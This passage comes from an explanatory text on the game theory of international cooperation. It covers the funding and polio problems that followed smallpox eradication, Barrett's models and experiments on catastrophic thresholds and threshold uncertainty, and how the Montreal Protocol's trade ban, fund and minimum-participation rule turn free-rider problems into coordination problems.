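Many poor countries, including India, had already tried to eliminate smallpox on their own. They failed because they lacked technical and managerial skill, so no promise about other countries' behaviour could have been enough. Barrett concludes that the campaign needed active help across borders as well as coordination. The two questions cover only what a country wants to do, so negotiators also need to ask whether it is able to do it.

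### Paying for the campaign

Unlike the decision to vaccinate, the decision to pay for that help was a game of chicken, as the table above classifies it. If nobody else had paid, the United States would still have gained by covering the entire international bill, because its savings of $150 million a year were worth about $5 billion in all, some 50 times the cost. But if the other rich countries had paid, it could have stopped vaccinating without contributing anything.

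*The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) acknowledges that money was scarce from start to finish, even though at least one country stood to gain by paying for everything and so, in theory, should have done so. The assembly backed eradication unanimously when no budget was attached, but the vote that attached one passed by a margin of two. For the first seven years, cash donations from all countries totaled less than $200,000 a year. The United States gave more than any other country, but the campaign met its needs only after others, especially Sweden, contributed. About a third of the international money came from compulsory contributions to the WHO, and the rest came from voluntary gifts and bilateral aid.

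Barrett gives two likely reasons for the shortage of donations. A country like the United States may have held back because it hoped others would pay and because it thought countries sharing the benefit should share the cost. The gains were also spread so thinly within each country that nobody lobbied hard for the programme. The failure of an earlier campaign against malaria also made governments wary, but that can't be the whole explanation, because donations stayed small even after the programme showed that eradication was feasible. Only the hope that others would pay is free riding in the strict sense, and it is hard to say how much of the shortage it caused.

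The states that hesitated to pay wanted smallpox gone and would have gained many times what it cost them. Negotiators who asked the two questions only about the decision to vaccinate would have missed the funding problem that almost made the campaign fail. Negotiators need to list the separate tasks in an enterprise and ask both questions about each one. For smallpox, the list would also include research into whether animals carried the virus, which was a single best effort because every state could use one team's answer.

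### Polio in 2026

The World Health Assembly resolved in 1988 to eradicate polio. In 2004, the WHO expected to reach zero cases by about 2005, and Barrett suggested that the weakest link might be the Nigerian state of Kano. Wild polio is now endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan. ABC Color's *Los talibanes vacunan a 12,8 millones de niños contra la polio* (2026) gives the Afghan case counts and Pakistan's count for 2024, and Arab News' *Pakistan confirms 12th polio case of 2026 ahead of nationwide vaccination drive* (2026) gives Pakistan's later counts.

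| Confirmed wild polio cases | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 25 | 21 | 42 (to 25 October) |
| Pakistan | 74 | 31 | 12 (to 4 December) |
| Both | 99 | 52 | 54 |

Polio cases in Pakistan have fallen far below the estimated 20,000 a year of the early 1990s. But an increase in Afghanistan has offset this year's progress, and every other country still has to vaccinate.

An American estimate from 1998 put the savings from ending polio vaccination after eradication at $1.5 billion a year, including $230 million for the United States. These savings depend on countries being able to stop vaccinating. The oral vaccine contains a weakened live virus, which can occasionally start to circulate and cause disease. Barrett warned in the 2006 chapter that ending vaccination might prove technically impossible. If so, eradication would yield little or no dividend, which would remove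 the case for treating polio as a coordination game.

Pakistan and Afghanistan both say they want to eradicate polio, and they coordinate their vaccination campaigns. Pakistan plans to reach more than 45 million children between 12 and 18 December. Arab News' *Pakistan to launch last nationwide polio vaccination campaign of this year* (2026) reports that Afghanistan will run a synchronized drive to keep the virus from crossing the border. The Taliban restricted and sometimes banned polio vaccination when they were insurgents, but they have allowed national campaigns since taking power in 2021. The latest is meant to cover 12.8 million children.

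But the Taliban have suspended house-to-house vaccination since October 2024, which the WHO says makes it harder to reach every child in the areas at greatest risk. Afghan health officials blame the rise in cases on refugees returning from Pakistan, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Both explanations may be partly right. Cases fell slightly in 2025, the first full year without house-to-house visits, so the suspension did not raise cases immediately, but the number of unvaccinated children may have grown in the meantime.

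Pakistan's government sends vaccinators door to door, but it can't protect them everywhere. IANS's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case in 2026 from Khyber Pakhtunkhwa* (2026) describes attacks on three consecutive days in November. Gunmen kidnapped four polio workers in Tank district, killed two police officers on their way to guard a team in Mohmand, and abducted a campaign supervisor in Jamrud. Militants and some hard-line clerics also spread the false claim that the vaccine causes infertility. Security restrictions have kept teams away from some children in Bannu district, which has had four of this year's 12 cases.

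A government's answers to the two questions are therefore less informative than they look, because other people may decide whether a vaccinator reaches a child. The militants in north-western Pakistan don't care whether Nigeria or India has eliminated polio. The Taliban could allow house-to-house visits in Afghanistan but so far have chosen not to, and much of the saving from eradication would go to countries that have had no polio for decades. Further pledges from those countries would do little to change either situation. They can help more by paying for the campaigns and pressing the Taliban to allow house-to-house visits again, while Pakistan tries to make Bannu safe enough for its own teams.

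## When the threat of catastrophe makes coordination possible

Countries had a reason to finish eradicating smallpox together, because afterwards they could all stop vaccinating. The threat of a disaster can give them a similar reason to act, if the disaster strikes whenever their combined effort falls short of a known level. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, found that fear of such a disaster can make up for weak enforcement between states, but only if governments know quite precisely how much effort is enough.

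### A model with a catastrophic threshold

A catastrophic threshold is the amount of collective effort, such as tonnes of emissions avoided, below which a disaster occurs. It differs from a tipping point, which is a number of participants.

In Barrett's model, N identical countries each choose how much to do. Country i does q_i units, Q is the total for all countries, and Q̄ is the threshold. The country receives

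$$\pi_i = \begin{cases} bQ - \tfrac{c}{2}q_i^2 & \text{if } Q \ge \bar{Q} \\ bQ - \tfrac{c}{2}q_i^2 - X & \text{if } Q < \bar{Q} \end{cases}$$

In the climate case, b is the gradual benefit that each unit brings to every country by slowing warming and so reducing damage. A country's cost rises with the square of the number of units it contributes, so its thirtieth unit costs far more than its first. X is the loss that every country suffers if the total falls even slightly short of the threshold. The model treats perhaps a century of decisions as one, so X includes damage in the distant future.

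Without a disaster to avoid, the countries would face the same gap as in Harstad's model. Each country acting for itself would do b/c units, but they would all do best if each did bN/c. Barrett assumes the threshold is higher still, so avoiding the disaster takes more effort than gradual damage alone would justify.

To see whether avoiding the disaster is worth it for everyone together, compare two plans. The countries can do Q̄/N each and just reach the threshold, or do bN/c each and suffer the loss. The first plan is at least as good if

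$$X \ge \frac{c}{2}\left(\frac{\bar{Q}}{N} - \frac{bN}{c}\right)^2$$

To see whether avoidance is also an equilibrium, suppose that all the other countries do their share. The remaining country can do its share too, or give up on the threshold and do only b/c. It does its share if

$$X \ge \frac{c}{2}\left(\frac{\bar{Q}}{N} - \frac{b}{c}\right)^2$$

These are Barrett's two conditions in a shorter form. They differ only in how much each country would do if it gave up on the threshold, which is bN/c units if countries decide together and b/c if one decides alone. A country deciding alone would save more effort by giving up, so the loss must be larger to keep it from doing so.

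Barrett works through a case with 20 countries in which b and c both equal 1 and the threshold is 600, so each country's share is 30 units.

| What countries do | Payoff |
|---|---|
| All do 30 units and avoid the disaster | 150 each |
| All do 20 units, the best response to gradual damage alone | 200 − X each |
| Nineteen do 30 units and one deserts, doing 1 unit | 570.5 − X for the deserter |
| All do 1 unit, each acting for itself | 19.5 − X each |

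If the loss X is below 50, the disaster isn't worth avoiding, because 200 − X is more than 150. If X is at least 420.5, no country gains by deserting, because 570.5 − X is at most 150. If X is 500, for example, a deserter would get 70.5 instead of 150.

Free riding returns when the loss from catastrophe is between 50 and 420.5. With a loss of 300, for example, a country gets 150 by doing its share and 270.5 by deserting. If every country acts for itself, each ends up with −280.5.

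Even when the loss is 500, doing almost nothing is still an equilibrium. If 19 countries do 1 unit each, the 20th would have to do 581 units to avoid the disaster, at a cost of nearly 169,000. So the countries are in a coordination game, which a treaty can resolve.

A treaty can do little in the region where free riding returns. Its members would have to threaten to let the disaster happen if any country left, and in this example they would never carry out the threat. They would rather do most of the work themselves and leave a smaller share to the country that left. If the threshold is 4,000, the threat is credible only for losses between 16,361.5 and 16,371.5, while the whole region runs from 16,200 to 19,800.5.

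This region exists only because action also brings gradual benefits. If b were zero, both conditions would require a loss of at least 450. The combined gradual benefits to 20 countries make it worth avoiding much smaller disasters, while the benefit to any one country barely changes its decision. Barrett instead attributes the region to a stronger temptation to desert when others' efforts also slow gradual warming. In this example, though, the temptation is slightly weaker, since a loss of 420.5 rather than 450 is enough to prevent desertion.

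### Why nobody would desert

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues had tested a simpler game with a known threshold. Six players received €40 each and, in each of ten rounds, paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund without communicating. If the fund reached €120, the players kept the money they had left. If it fell short, each had a 90 per cent chance of losing it all.

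If every player paid €2 in every round, the group would reach the target and each player would keep €20. If nobody paid, each player would keep €4 on average. Only five of the ten groups reached the target, even though players could keep five times as much by doing so.

Barrett thinks that these groups failed mainly because the players couldn't communicate, whereas governments can negotiate a treaty. To test whether such a treaty would hold, Barrett simplified the game to a single payment and supposed that all six players had agreed to pay €20. If one of them left, the other five could pay €84 between them and leave the deserter to choose whether to pay the remaining €36. The deserter would keep €4 if it paid and an average of €4, a tenth of the original €40, if it refused. Either amount is less than the €20 it would have kept as a member. If it paid, the others would keep €23.20 each.

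That calculation assumes that the five can commit to their payments first. Barrett justifies this by the rule that treaties bind their parties. A spiteful deserter could still refuse to pay, since it would lose nothing on average. But a deserter wouldn't gain even if the others went on contributing €20 each, because paying nothing would leave the fund at €100 and the deserter would again expect €4.

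Barrett's larger model gives the same result. With a threshold of 600 and a loss of 500, a country that left the treaty would contribute about 32.6 units, compared with 30 as a member.

Communication seems to help in the laboratory, though the evidence from small groups is weak. *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change in a public goods game* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) used a similar design, in which groups that missed the target had a 50 per cent chance of losing everything. Five of ten groups reached the target without communication, and seven of ten did when players could announce non-binding pledges. A difference of two groups could easily be due to chance. The reward for success was also small, because players kept €20 if everyone paid a fair share and an average of €17 if nobody paid.

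### Why an uncertain threshold is different from an uncertain loss

Suppose governments know the threshold but not how bad the disaster would be. If losses of 400 and 600 are equally likely, a country that cares only about its average payoff treats the loss as 500. Falling even slightly short of the threshold still brings that whole expected loss, so the countries can coordinate as before.

Uncertainty about the threshold is much more damaging. Suppose the loss is still 500, but the threshold could be anywhere between 500 and 700, with every value equally likely. The countries can remove all risk by doing 35 units each, for a total of 700. If one country does one unit less, the chance of disaster rises by only half a percentage point. That country loses 2.5 on average from the added risk and 1 in gradual benefits, but saves nearly 35.

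The same unit is worth 70 to the 20 countries together, so each country wants it done but would rather another country did it. If they all follow their own interest, each does 1 unit and the disaster is certain. Uncertainty gives the countries a collective reason to do 700 units instead of 600, but it removes each country's own reason to do its share.

| Where the threshold may lie | Smallest loss for which removing all risk is worth it for everyone together | Smallest loss for which coordination is enough to remove it |
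|---|---|---|
| Exactly 600 | 50 | 420.5 |
| 590 to 610 | 55 | 590 |
| 550 to 650 | 78 | 3,150 |
| 500 to 700 | 113 | 6,800 |
| 450 to 750 | 153 | 10,950 |

The last column follows from Barrett's equation for each country's best choice. Barrett's published table has higher figures for the uncertain cases, from 8,703 for the narrowest range to 13,323 for the widest, apparently because of an extra factor of N. The difference matters most for the narrowest range, where the published figure implies that even slight uncertainty would rule out coordination unless the loss were enormous. The equation implies that countries could still coordinate if the loss were somewhat larger than before.

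Most kinds of uncertainty are less favourable than this example, which has a definite upper limit at which countries can be sure they are safe. If the possible thresholds instead follow a bell curve, some risk always remains and there is no obvious amount to agree on. *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?* (Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2016) studies the same issue for any risk that falls as total contributions rise. It also finds that the shape of the curve relating risk to contributions can strongly affect whether cooperation is feasible.

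Barrett's conclusion differs from a well-known argument about extreme climate risk. In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman derived what he called the "dismal theorem". It concerns "fat-tailed" risks, where the probability of a catastrophe falls only slowly as its size increases. If the probability falls no faster than the harm to welfare grows, the expected gain from cutting emissions is infinite, and the world should do everything it can to cut them.

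Barrett points out that under Weitzman's assumptions countries wouldn't need to coordinate, because an infinite expected gain would justify any sacrifice by a single country, whatever the others did. No country behaves this way. Weitzman's theorem requires that the harm to welfare has no upper limit, which, as the economist Kenneth Arrow observed, implies that people place an infinite value on a small reduction in their risk of death. In Barrett's model, losses count in proportion to their size, so fat tails make little difference. A country's decision depends on how much one more unit of its own effort reduces the probability of disaster, and that reduction is very small when the threshold is very uncertain.

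### Testing the difference in the laboratory

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested these predictions with 400 students in Magdeburg, using a chip game much like their later one on pledge and review. Ten groups of ten students played each of the game's four versions. Each player had ten cheap chips worth €0.10 each and ten expensive ones worth €1 each, and every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group.

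In the basic version, every player lost €15 if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips. In the other versions, the loss could be from €10 to €20, the threshold could be from 100 to 200 chips, or both were uncertain. A computerised spinning wheel picked the uncertain values after the players had contributed. As in the later game, the players announced non-binding targets and pledges before contributing.

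| | Both known | Loss uncertain | Threshold uncertain | Both uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that avoided the disaster | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Average proposed target (chips) | 152 | 149 | 166 | 167 |
| Average pledges, group total | 147 | 144 | 158 | 155 |
| Average contributions, group total | 151 | 156 | 77 | 80 |
| Players who gave at least what they pledged | 98% | 98% | 18% | 25% |

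Both failures in the basic version happened because one player contributed far less than promised. Uncertainty about the loss did not harm coordination. When the threshold was uncertain, players proposed higher targets but contributed about half as much as the groups that knew the threshold. Only four of these 20 groups reduced the chance of disaster at all, the best of them to 80 per cent, and all four still suffered it.

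The players' incentives explain most of this. With a known threshold of 150 and exactly 150 chips coming in, a player who held back an expensive chip would save €1 and lose €15.05. With an uncertain threshold, holding back a chip near the top of the range would save €1 and cost only €0.20 on average. The players' announcements also differed. When they knew the threshold, 83 per cent proposed exactly 150 in the basic version. When they didn't, many proposed less than 200, the best total for the group, because they thought a lower target would be more credible and encourage others to give.

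The theory wrongly predicted that players would contribute nothing when the threshold was uncertain. When only the threshold was uncertain, 30 per cent gave nothing and 36 per cent gave exactly ten chips, the number they could buy cheaply. As in the pledge-and-review game, players gave more than self-interested players would, but the extra contributions rarely reduced the chance of disaster.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, went on to test how narrow the uncertainty must be. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.05 to its owner, a net cost of €0.95. If the threshold may lie anywhere in a range W chips wide, the chip also reduces the expected loss by €15/W. A player whose group is close to the top of the range therefore contributes it if

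$$\frac{15}{W} \ge 0.95, \quad \text{or} \quad W \le 15.8$$

The experiment used the same game with five ranges centred on 150 and ten groups for each.

| Possible threshold | Width of range | Theory predicts success | Groups certain to avoid the disaster | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | Yes | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | Yes | 4 of 10 | 80% |
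| 140 to 160 | 20 | No | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | No | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | No | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The dividing line was in about the right place. Widening the range from 10 chips to 20 eliminated success. But even on the favourable side of the line, six of ten groups left themselves at some risk of catastrophe, though each had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding it. The results for the known threshold and the widest range match those from 2012, so they probably come from the same games and aren't a separate confirmation.

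A range of 145 to 155 means knowing the threshold to within about 3 per cent. Climate scientists know their thresholds far less precisely. Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate that the large polar ice sheets could become unstable at a carbon dioxide concentration anywhere between 350 and 550 parts per million. The warming limits that governments have adopted don't remove this uncertainty, because disaster may begin above or below the agreed number.

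A threshold may help even when countries don't know exactly where it is. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, cite an experiment in which groups cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with none. Talking about dangerous climate change may therefore have led countries to do more than they would have done about gradual warming, but still not enough.

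### What changes when countries differ, disagree or decide repeatedly

Barrett's model assumes that the countries are identical, but real countries differ in what they would lose and what they can afford. Coordination can still succeed despite some differences. Suppose that, in the case with a threshold of 600, 19 countries would each lose 500 in the disaster and the twentieth would lose nothing. The twentieth would do only 1 unit, and the others would have to do about 31.5 each. They would still be willing, because a loss of 466 is enough to deter a country from abandoning a share that size, and each of them faces a loss of 500. If two countries had nothing to lose, the others would each need to face a loss of at least 519, so coordination would fail.

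Tavoni and colleagues tested the effect of inequality by making half the players in some groups poorer. When players could start choosing their payments, the rich ones had €40 left and the poor ones had €28. Only two of ten unequal groups succeeded without communication, compared with six of ten when players could make pledges. In the successful groups, rich players made up for the difference by paying more in the later rounds. In the failed groups, rich players paid an average of €12.83 each over the whole game, while poor players paid €18.17. The poor players were not willing to make up for the rich players' inaction, so a known threshold may not be enough if governments can't agree on how to share the cost.

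The model also assumes that all countries hold the same beliefs. Uncertainty about the loss is harmless only if governments share an estimate of the average loss. Suppose that most governments expect a loss of 500 but one expects 300. That government thinks it will get 270.5 by deserting and 150 by staying, so it deserts, even if scientists have located the threshold exactly. Disagreement about the size of the loss can therefore do as much harm as uncertainty about the threshold.

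The third simplification is that countries decide only once. In practice, they can watch one another and may learn more about the threshold as they approach it. Some complex systems recover more slowly from disturbances as they near an abrupt change, which might give a warning. But the warning can be false or fail to appear, and Barrett cautions that by the time it appears, stopping quickly may be very expensive or impossible.

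Hurlstone and colleagues tested the effect of a late warning with 240 participants at the University of Western Australia. Groups of six played ten rounds. Each player started with $40 and lost 90 per cent of whatever remained if the group's contributions fell short of a threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others learned that it was between $108 and $132.

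The narrower warning increased cooperation and made disaster less likely, but not reliably. The wider one had no such effect. Cooperation was still possible after starting with a lot of uncertainty, but a warning had to be precise to help.

Groups that received no warning still contributed about $101 on average, close to the $107 that would have served them best and far above the $11 that the theory predicts for self-interested players. The theory therefore seems better at predicting which conditions make cooperation harder than at predicting how much people will give.

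Over longer periods, the people who pay and the people who would suffer may not be the same. Diplomats can settle how today's governments share a burden, but future generations cannot take part in the talks. In *International Climate Agreements and the Scream of Greta*, Maggi and Staiger (2022) model a possible climate catastrophe in which each generation's policies affect later generations as well as other countries. They find important limits on what agreements can achieve, even in the best circumstances.

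Students playing with their own money also differ from negotiators who answer to voters. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016), groups chose representatives to play a collective-risk game for them and could vote them out afterwards. The players favoured representatives who pressed the other side to contribute. Elections might therefore produce tougher bargaining than the student games do, though they would not necessarily make agreement impossible.

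### The millennium bug, drug resistance and nuclear weapons

Barrett (2016), in *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe*, applied this approach beyond climate change to the millennium bug, drug resistance and nuclear arms control.

The millennium bug was a flaw in computer programs that stored only the last two digits of the year and might have failed when 1999 became 2000. Barrett used it in 2013 as an example of a known threshold with an uncertain loss, because everyone knew the deadline but not how much damage the failures would do. The world prepared, and no catastrophe followed. Barrett acknowledged that nobody will ever know whether the preparations prevented one or the fears were exaggerated.

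The economist John Quiggin is more critical. In *The Y2K scare*, he estimates that the world spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the problem and judges most of that money unproductive or misdirected in retrospect. The two views are compatible, because the theory predicts that countries will act when they expect a large loss, whether or not they are right to expect it. But Y2K is weak evidence for coordination between states, because a country that repaired its own computers kept much of the benefit and so had good reason to do the work whatever others did.

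The threshold for drug resistance is harder to locate. Heavy use of a drug favors resistant microbes because it kills their competitors. But resistance can make microbes less fit when the drug is absent, so susceptible strains outcompete resistant ones when people use little of it. The critical level of use lies somewhere in between. If health authorities knew that level and resistance spread freely across borders, countries could agree to stay below it. Because the authorities don't know it, a country that uses slightly more of the drug gets the whole benefit of treating its patients and adds only a little to a risk that all countries share.

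In *Analyzing antimicrobial resistance as a series of collective action problems*, Weldon, Liddell and colleagues (2024) warn against reducing resistance, which kills more than 1.27 million people a year, to a single type of problem. They identify at least nine, according to the University of Cambridge's Centre for Law, Medicine and Life Sciences. For instance, developing a new antibiotic may need only one capable group, while limiting the use of existing ones requires many countries to cooperate. Locating a threshold for drug use would help countries limit use but wouldn't pay for research into new antibiotics.

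The economist Thomas Schelling gave Barrett an extreme example of a known threshold from nuclear policy. Schelling recalled speculation from about 50 years earlier that the atmosphere could tolerate only so many nuclear explosions before one more would kill everything on the Earth's surface. Somebody suggested that if scientists could establish the limit, states should detonate enough bombs to come close to it, so that nobody would dare use another. The proposal was never a serious plan, but it fits the model exactly, because the next explosion would destroy the country that caused it along with everyone else.

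In real arms control, no government knows how many weapons would make a war catastrophic for the whole world, so keeping a few more adds little to the danger it perceives. It may also want those weapons to gain an advantage over a rival, a motive that Barrett's model leaves out. So even if the threshold were known precisely, states might not reach an agreement unless each could see that the other was disarming.

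## How to turn a free-rider problem into a coordination problem

Few global problems have a precisely known threshold for catastrophe. For the rest, negotiators who want countries to coordinate have to change what each country gains by joining. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, did this by banning trade with non-members and later by paying poorer members.

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and eye damage. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners and foams, drift upwards and destroy this ozone. A country that gave up CFCs would pay the whole cost of switching, but everyone would benefit from a thicker ozone layer. The first version of the Montreal Protocol required members to halve their CFCs over 12 years, and 24 countries and the European Community signed it on the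 first day. Every country has since joined, and the parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

### The ban, the fund and the starting rule

Under the original trade ban, set out in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, members had to stop importing the controlled substances from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. They then had to list products containing the substances and ban imports of those too. They also had to study whether they could ban imports of goods made with the substances but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a CFC solvent. Experts judged this last ban impractical (Barrett 2008), and the parties never adopted it.

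Originally, only developing-country members had to stop exporting the substances to outsiders. The amended version of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* extends the export ban to all members and treats a country as an outsider for any substance whose limits it has not accepted. A country that joined in 1987 and ignored the later amendments would face the ban on the chemicals those amendments added. Even a country that never signs can escape the ban if members agree that it fully meets the treaty's limits and it has reported the data to show this.

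The treaty limits each member's production and its consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. A member therefore can't meet its obligations by closing its own factories and buying the same chemicals abroad.

In 1990 the parties added the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of complying. Rich members finance it according to the scale the United Nations uses to divide its own budget, and they had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. Developing countries also had easier limits at first, but they had to reach the same end point as everyone else.

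The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 16* sets the conditions for the treaty to take effect. At least eleven countries or regional organisations had to ratify it, and together they had to account for two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption of the substances in 1986. Enough of them ratified in time for the treaty to take effect on the earliest possible date, 1 January 1989.

India's decision shows the ban and the fund working together. India at first refused to join because it planned to produce and use more CFCs. It changed its mind in 1992. By then, its potential export market was shrinking as other countries joined, and rich members had promised to help pay for the switch away from CFCs, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

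### Finding the tipping point

The trade model in *Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement in sustaining international environmental cooperation* adds a ban on trade between members and outsiders to the earlier dilemma with 20 countries. Acting still costs a country 1 and gives every country b = 0.15, but each country now also loses g for every country it can't trade with.

Suppose that z other countries have joined. The remaining country compares

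$$\text{joining: } b(z+1) - 1 - g(N-z-1)$$

$$\text{staying out: } bz - gz$$

and does at least as well by joining if

$$z \ge \frac{N-1}{2} + \frac{1-b}{2g}$$

The first term on the right comes from trade. A country that joins regains its trade with members and loses its trade with outsiders, and the two effects cancel out when half of the other countries are members, which is 9.5 when there are 20 countries in total. Each member beyond that raises the net gain from joining by 2g, because the country has one more partner to gain and one fewer to lose. The second term is the number of extra members needed to make up for the net cost of acting, which is 1 − b, or 0.85 here.

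If g is 0.1, each extra member is worth 0.2, so covering 0.85 takes another 4.25 members. Adding these to the 9.5 gives 13.75, so joining is the better choice once 14 others have joined.

| Other countries already in | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.75 | 0 | Stay out |
| 7 | −1.00 | 0.35 | Stay out |
| 13 | 0.50 | 0.65 | Stay out |
| 14 | 0.75 | 0.70 | Join |
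| 19 | 2.00 | 0.95 | Join |

With the ban, the game has two equilibria, one in which no country joins the treaty and one in which every country does. No country wants to join first, but once all have joined, each gets 2 and would get only 0.95 by leaving. Without the ban, a country leaving a full treaty would get 2.85, which is why membership stopped at seven in the original dilemma.

A harsher ban lowers the tipping point. At g = 0.2, a country does better by joining once 12 others have joined, but no value of g brings that number below 10. A milder ban raises the tipping point, to 17 at g = 0.06. Below about g = 0.045, a country would rather stay out even if all 19 others had joined, so the problem is still a prisoners' dilemma and the ban has only made trade more difficult.

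The tipping point is always above half of the other countries, so a government that thinks each of them is as likely to stay out as to join will stay out. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, reach a similar result for tariffs. When outsiders can retaliate against members' tariffs with their own, linking trade to a public good produces either a prisoners' dilemma or a coordination game. Even in the coordination game, joining is the riskier choice for a government that is unsure what others will do.

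If outsiders can't retaliate, the link may also produce a game of chicken, in which only some countries join, or make joining the best choice whatever the others do, depending on how much countries value trade. William Nordhaus's proposal for a climate club, whose members would put a tariff on imports from non-members, assumes that all countries have agreed beforehand not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that countries would keep this promise, because a country refrains from imposing tariffs only when it expects tariffs in return.

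The model treats all trading partners as equally important, but losing access to the American market hurts much more than losing access to a small island's. A country that neither makes CFCs nor buys much that contains them has little to lose from trade restrictions. For negotiators, the share of relevant trade inside the treaty therefore matters more than the number of members. Montreal's requirement of two-thirds of world consumption is closer to the right measure than its requirement of eleven ratifications.

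### What payments add

A payment for joining lowers the tipping point for the country that receives it. If the payment is 0.3, the net cost of acting falls from 0.85 to 0.55, and the calculation gives 12.25, so joining is worthwhile once 13 others have joined. That is only one fewer than without the payment, but the difference can decide whether a treaty stalls.

Suppose 13 of the 20 countries are rich and 7 are poor, and the rich ones have joined. Without a payment, the first poor country would get 0.50 by joining and 0.65 by staying out, so it stays out, and so do the other six. With a payment of 0.30, the first poor country would get 0.80 by joining, so it joins. Joining is then even more attractive for each later country.

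The fund would cost 2.1 in all, or about 0.16 for each rich country. Even after this contribution, a rich country's payoff would rise from 0.25 in a treaty of 13 countries to 1.84 in a treaty of 20. No rich country would do better by staying out to avoid paying. If one stayed out, only 12 countries would be in the treaty, the payment would no longer be enough to attract the first poor country, and the country that stayed out would get 0.60.

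But a rich country might join and then not pay. The first poor country needs slightly more than 0.15 to join, so six of the 13 rich countries could keep their money and the fund would still work. Each rich country would like to be among the six. Once everyone is in, a poor country gets 2 by staying, even without payment, and 0.95 by leaving, so the rich countries also have a reason to stop paying. Poor countries can foresee this and may ask for the money early.

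The smallpox campaign had the same difficulty with its donors, and the Multilateral Fund has it to some extent. The parties replenish the fund every three years, after a technical panel estimates the need. For 2027–29 the panel's estimates ranged from $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion, according to a meeting report by the Ozone Secretariat. In November the parties agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new money and the rest is carried over, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The previous replenishment was a record $965 million. The shortfall looks like free riding among the payers, though the large carry-over suggests that recipients could not spend all the money they already had. The fund now also pays for cutting hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases that replaced many ozone-depleting chemicals, under the Kigali Amendment of 2016.

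Without a trade ban, payments would have been far more expensive. In the example, each of the seven poor countries would need at least 0.85 to join, for a total of 5.95 instead of 2.1. The rich countries would also lose their reason to stay. Each would get about 1.54 in a full treaty after paying its share of the larger bill, compared with 2.85 if it left.

### Why members would carry out the ban

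A ban also hurts the countries that impose it. In a treaty of 15 members with g at 0.1, each member loses 0.5 by refusing to trade with the five outsiders. If outsiders expect the members to trade with them anyway, the threat of a ban won't make them join.

Montreal's members had a reason of their own to carry out the ban, which was to stop leakage. If trade stays open, members' cuts raise the price of CFCs, factories outside the treaty expand, and part of what the members have achieved is lost. Suppose that a treaty has k members and that open trade would undo a share l of their effort. Ignoring any effect on membership, the members are better off with the ban if

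$$b k l > g(N-k)$$

The left side is the benefit that each member saves by stopping the leakage, and the right side is the trade it gives up.

| Members | Leakage needed to make the ban worthwhile for members |
|---|---|
| 10 | 67% |
| 15 | 22% |
| 19 | 3.5% |

So the threat becomes more credible as membership grows. A small group would gain on balance from imposing the ban only if leakage were very high, which is another reason for a treaty to start with many members.

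Barrett wrote in 2008 that members had never had to impose the restrictions, because the threat was enough. This may be slightly too strong, since the import ban applied from 1990 and India was outside the treaty until 1992. But India was mostly concerned about the market it expected to lose, so the prospect of the ban probably influenced it more than the ban itself.

The Kyoto Protocol's penalties had no such support. Under rules the parties agreed in 2001, a country that exceeded its emissions limit by 100 tonnes had to make an extra cut of 130 tonnes in the next period. But it also had to approve its own limit for that period, so it could demand a generous one and cancel out the penalty. The parties could also bar an offender from trading emission permits. Barring a large seller would have raised the price of permits and hurt the countries that needed to buy them, including some that had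 kept their promises.

Montreal's trade ban is hard to copy for carbon dioxide because nearly every traded good takes energy to make. Identical products from the same country can cause very different emissions, depending on where the factories get their electricity. A border tax on those emissions could reduce leakage if customs officers could measure them, but much of the temptation to free ride would remain. A ban on all trade with outsiders would be severe enough to deter free riding, but Barrett argues that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe.

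### How states can commit without going first

Even with a credible ban, the early members of a treaty take a risk. In the example with g at 0.1, a treaty that stalled at ten members would leave each of them with a payoff of −0.5, which is worse than having no treaty.

A minimum participation rule removes this risk. *Reaching for the Threshold*, a 2025 article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, presents such rules as an answer to uncertainty about whether other states will cooperate. Its abstract compares the rules to a "provision point", a minimum that contributions must reach before a project goes ahead.

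Suppose that the treaty and its trade ban take effect only when 15 of the 20 countries have ratified. A government deciding whether to ratify can find itself in one of three positions:

- If fewer than 14 others ratify, nothing happens, and its own ratification costs it nothing.
- If exactly 14 others ratify, its ratification brings the treaty into force. It gets 0.75 instead of 0.
- If 15 or more others ratify, the treaty takes effect anyway, and the country does better inside than outside.

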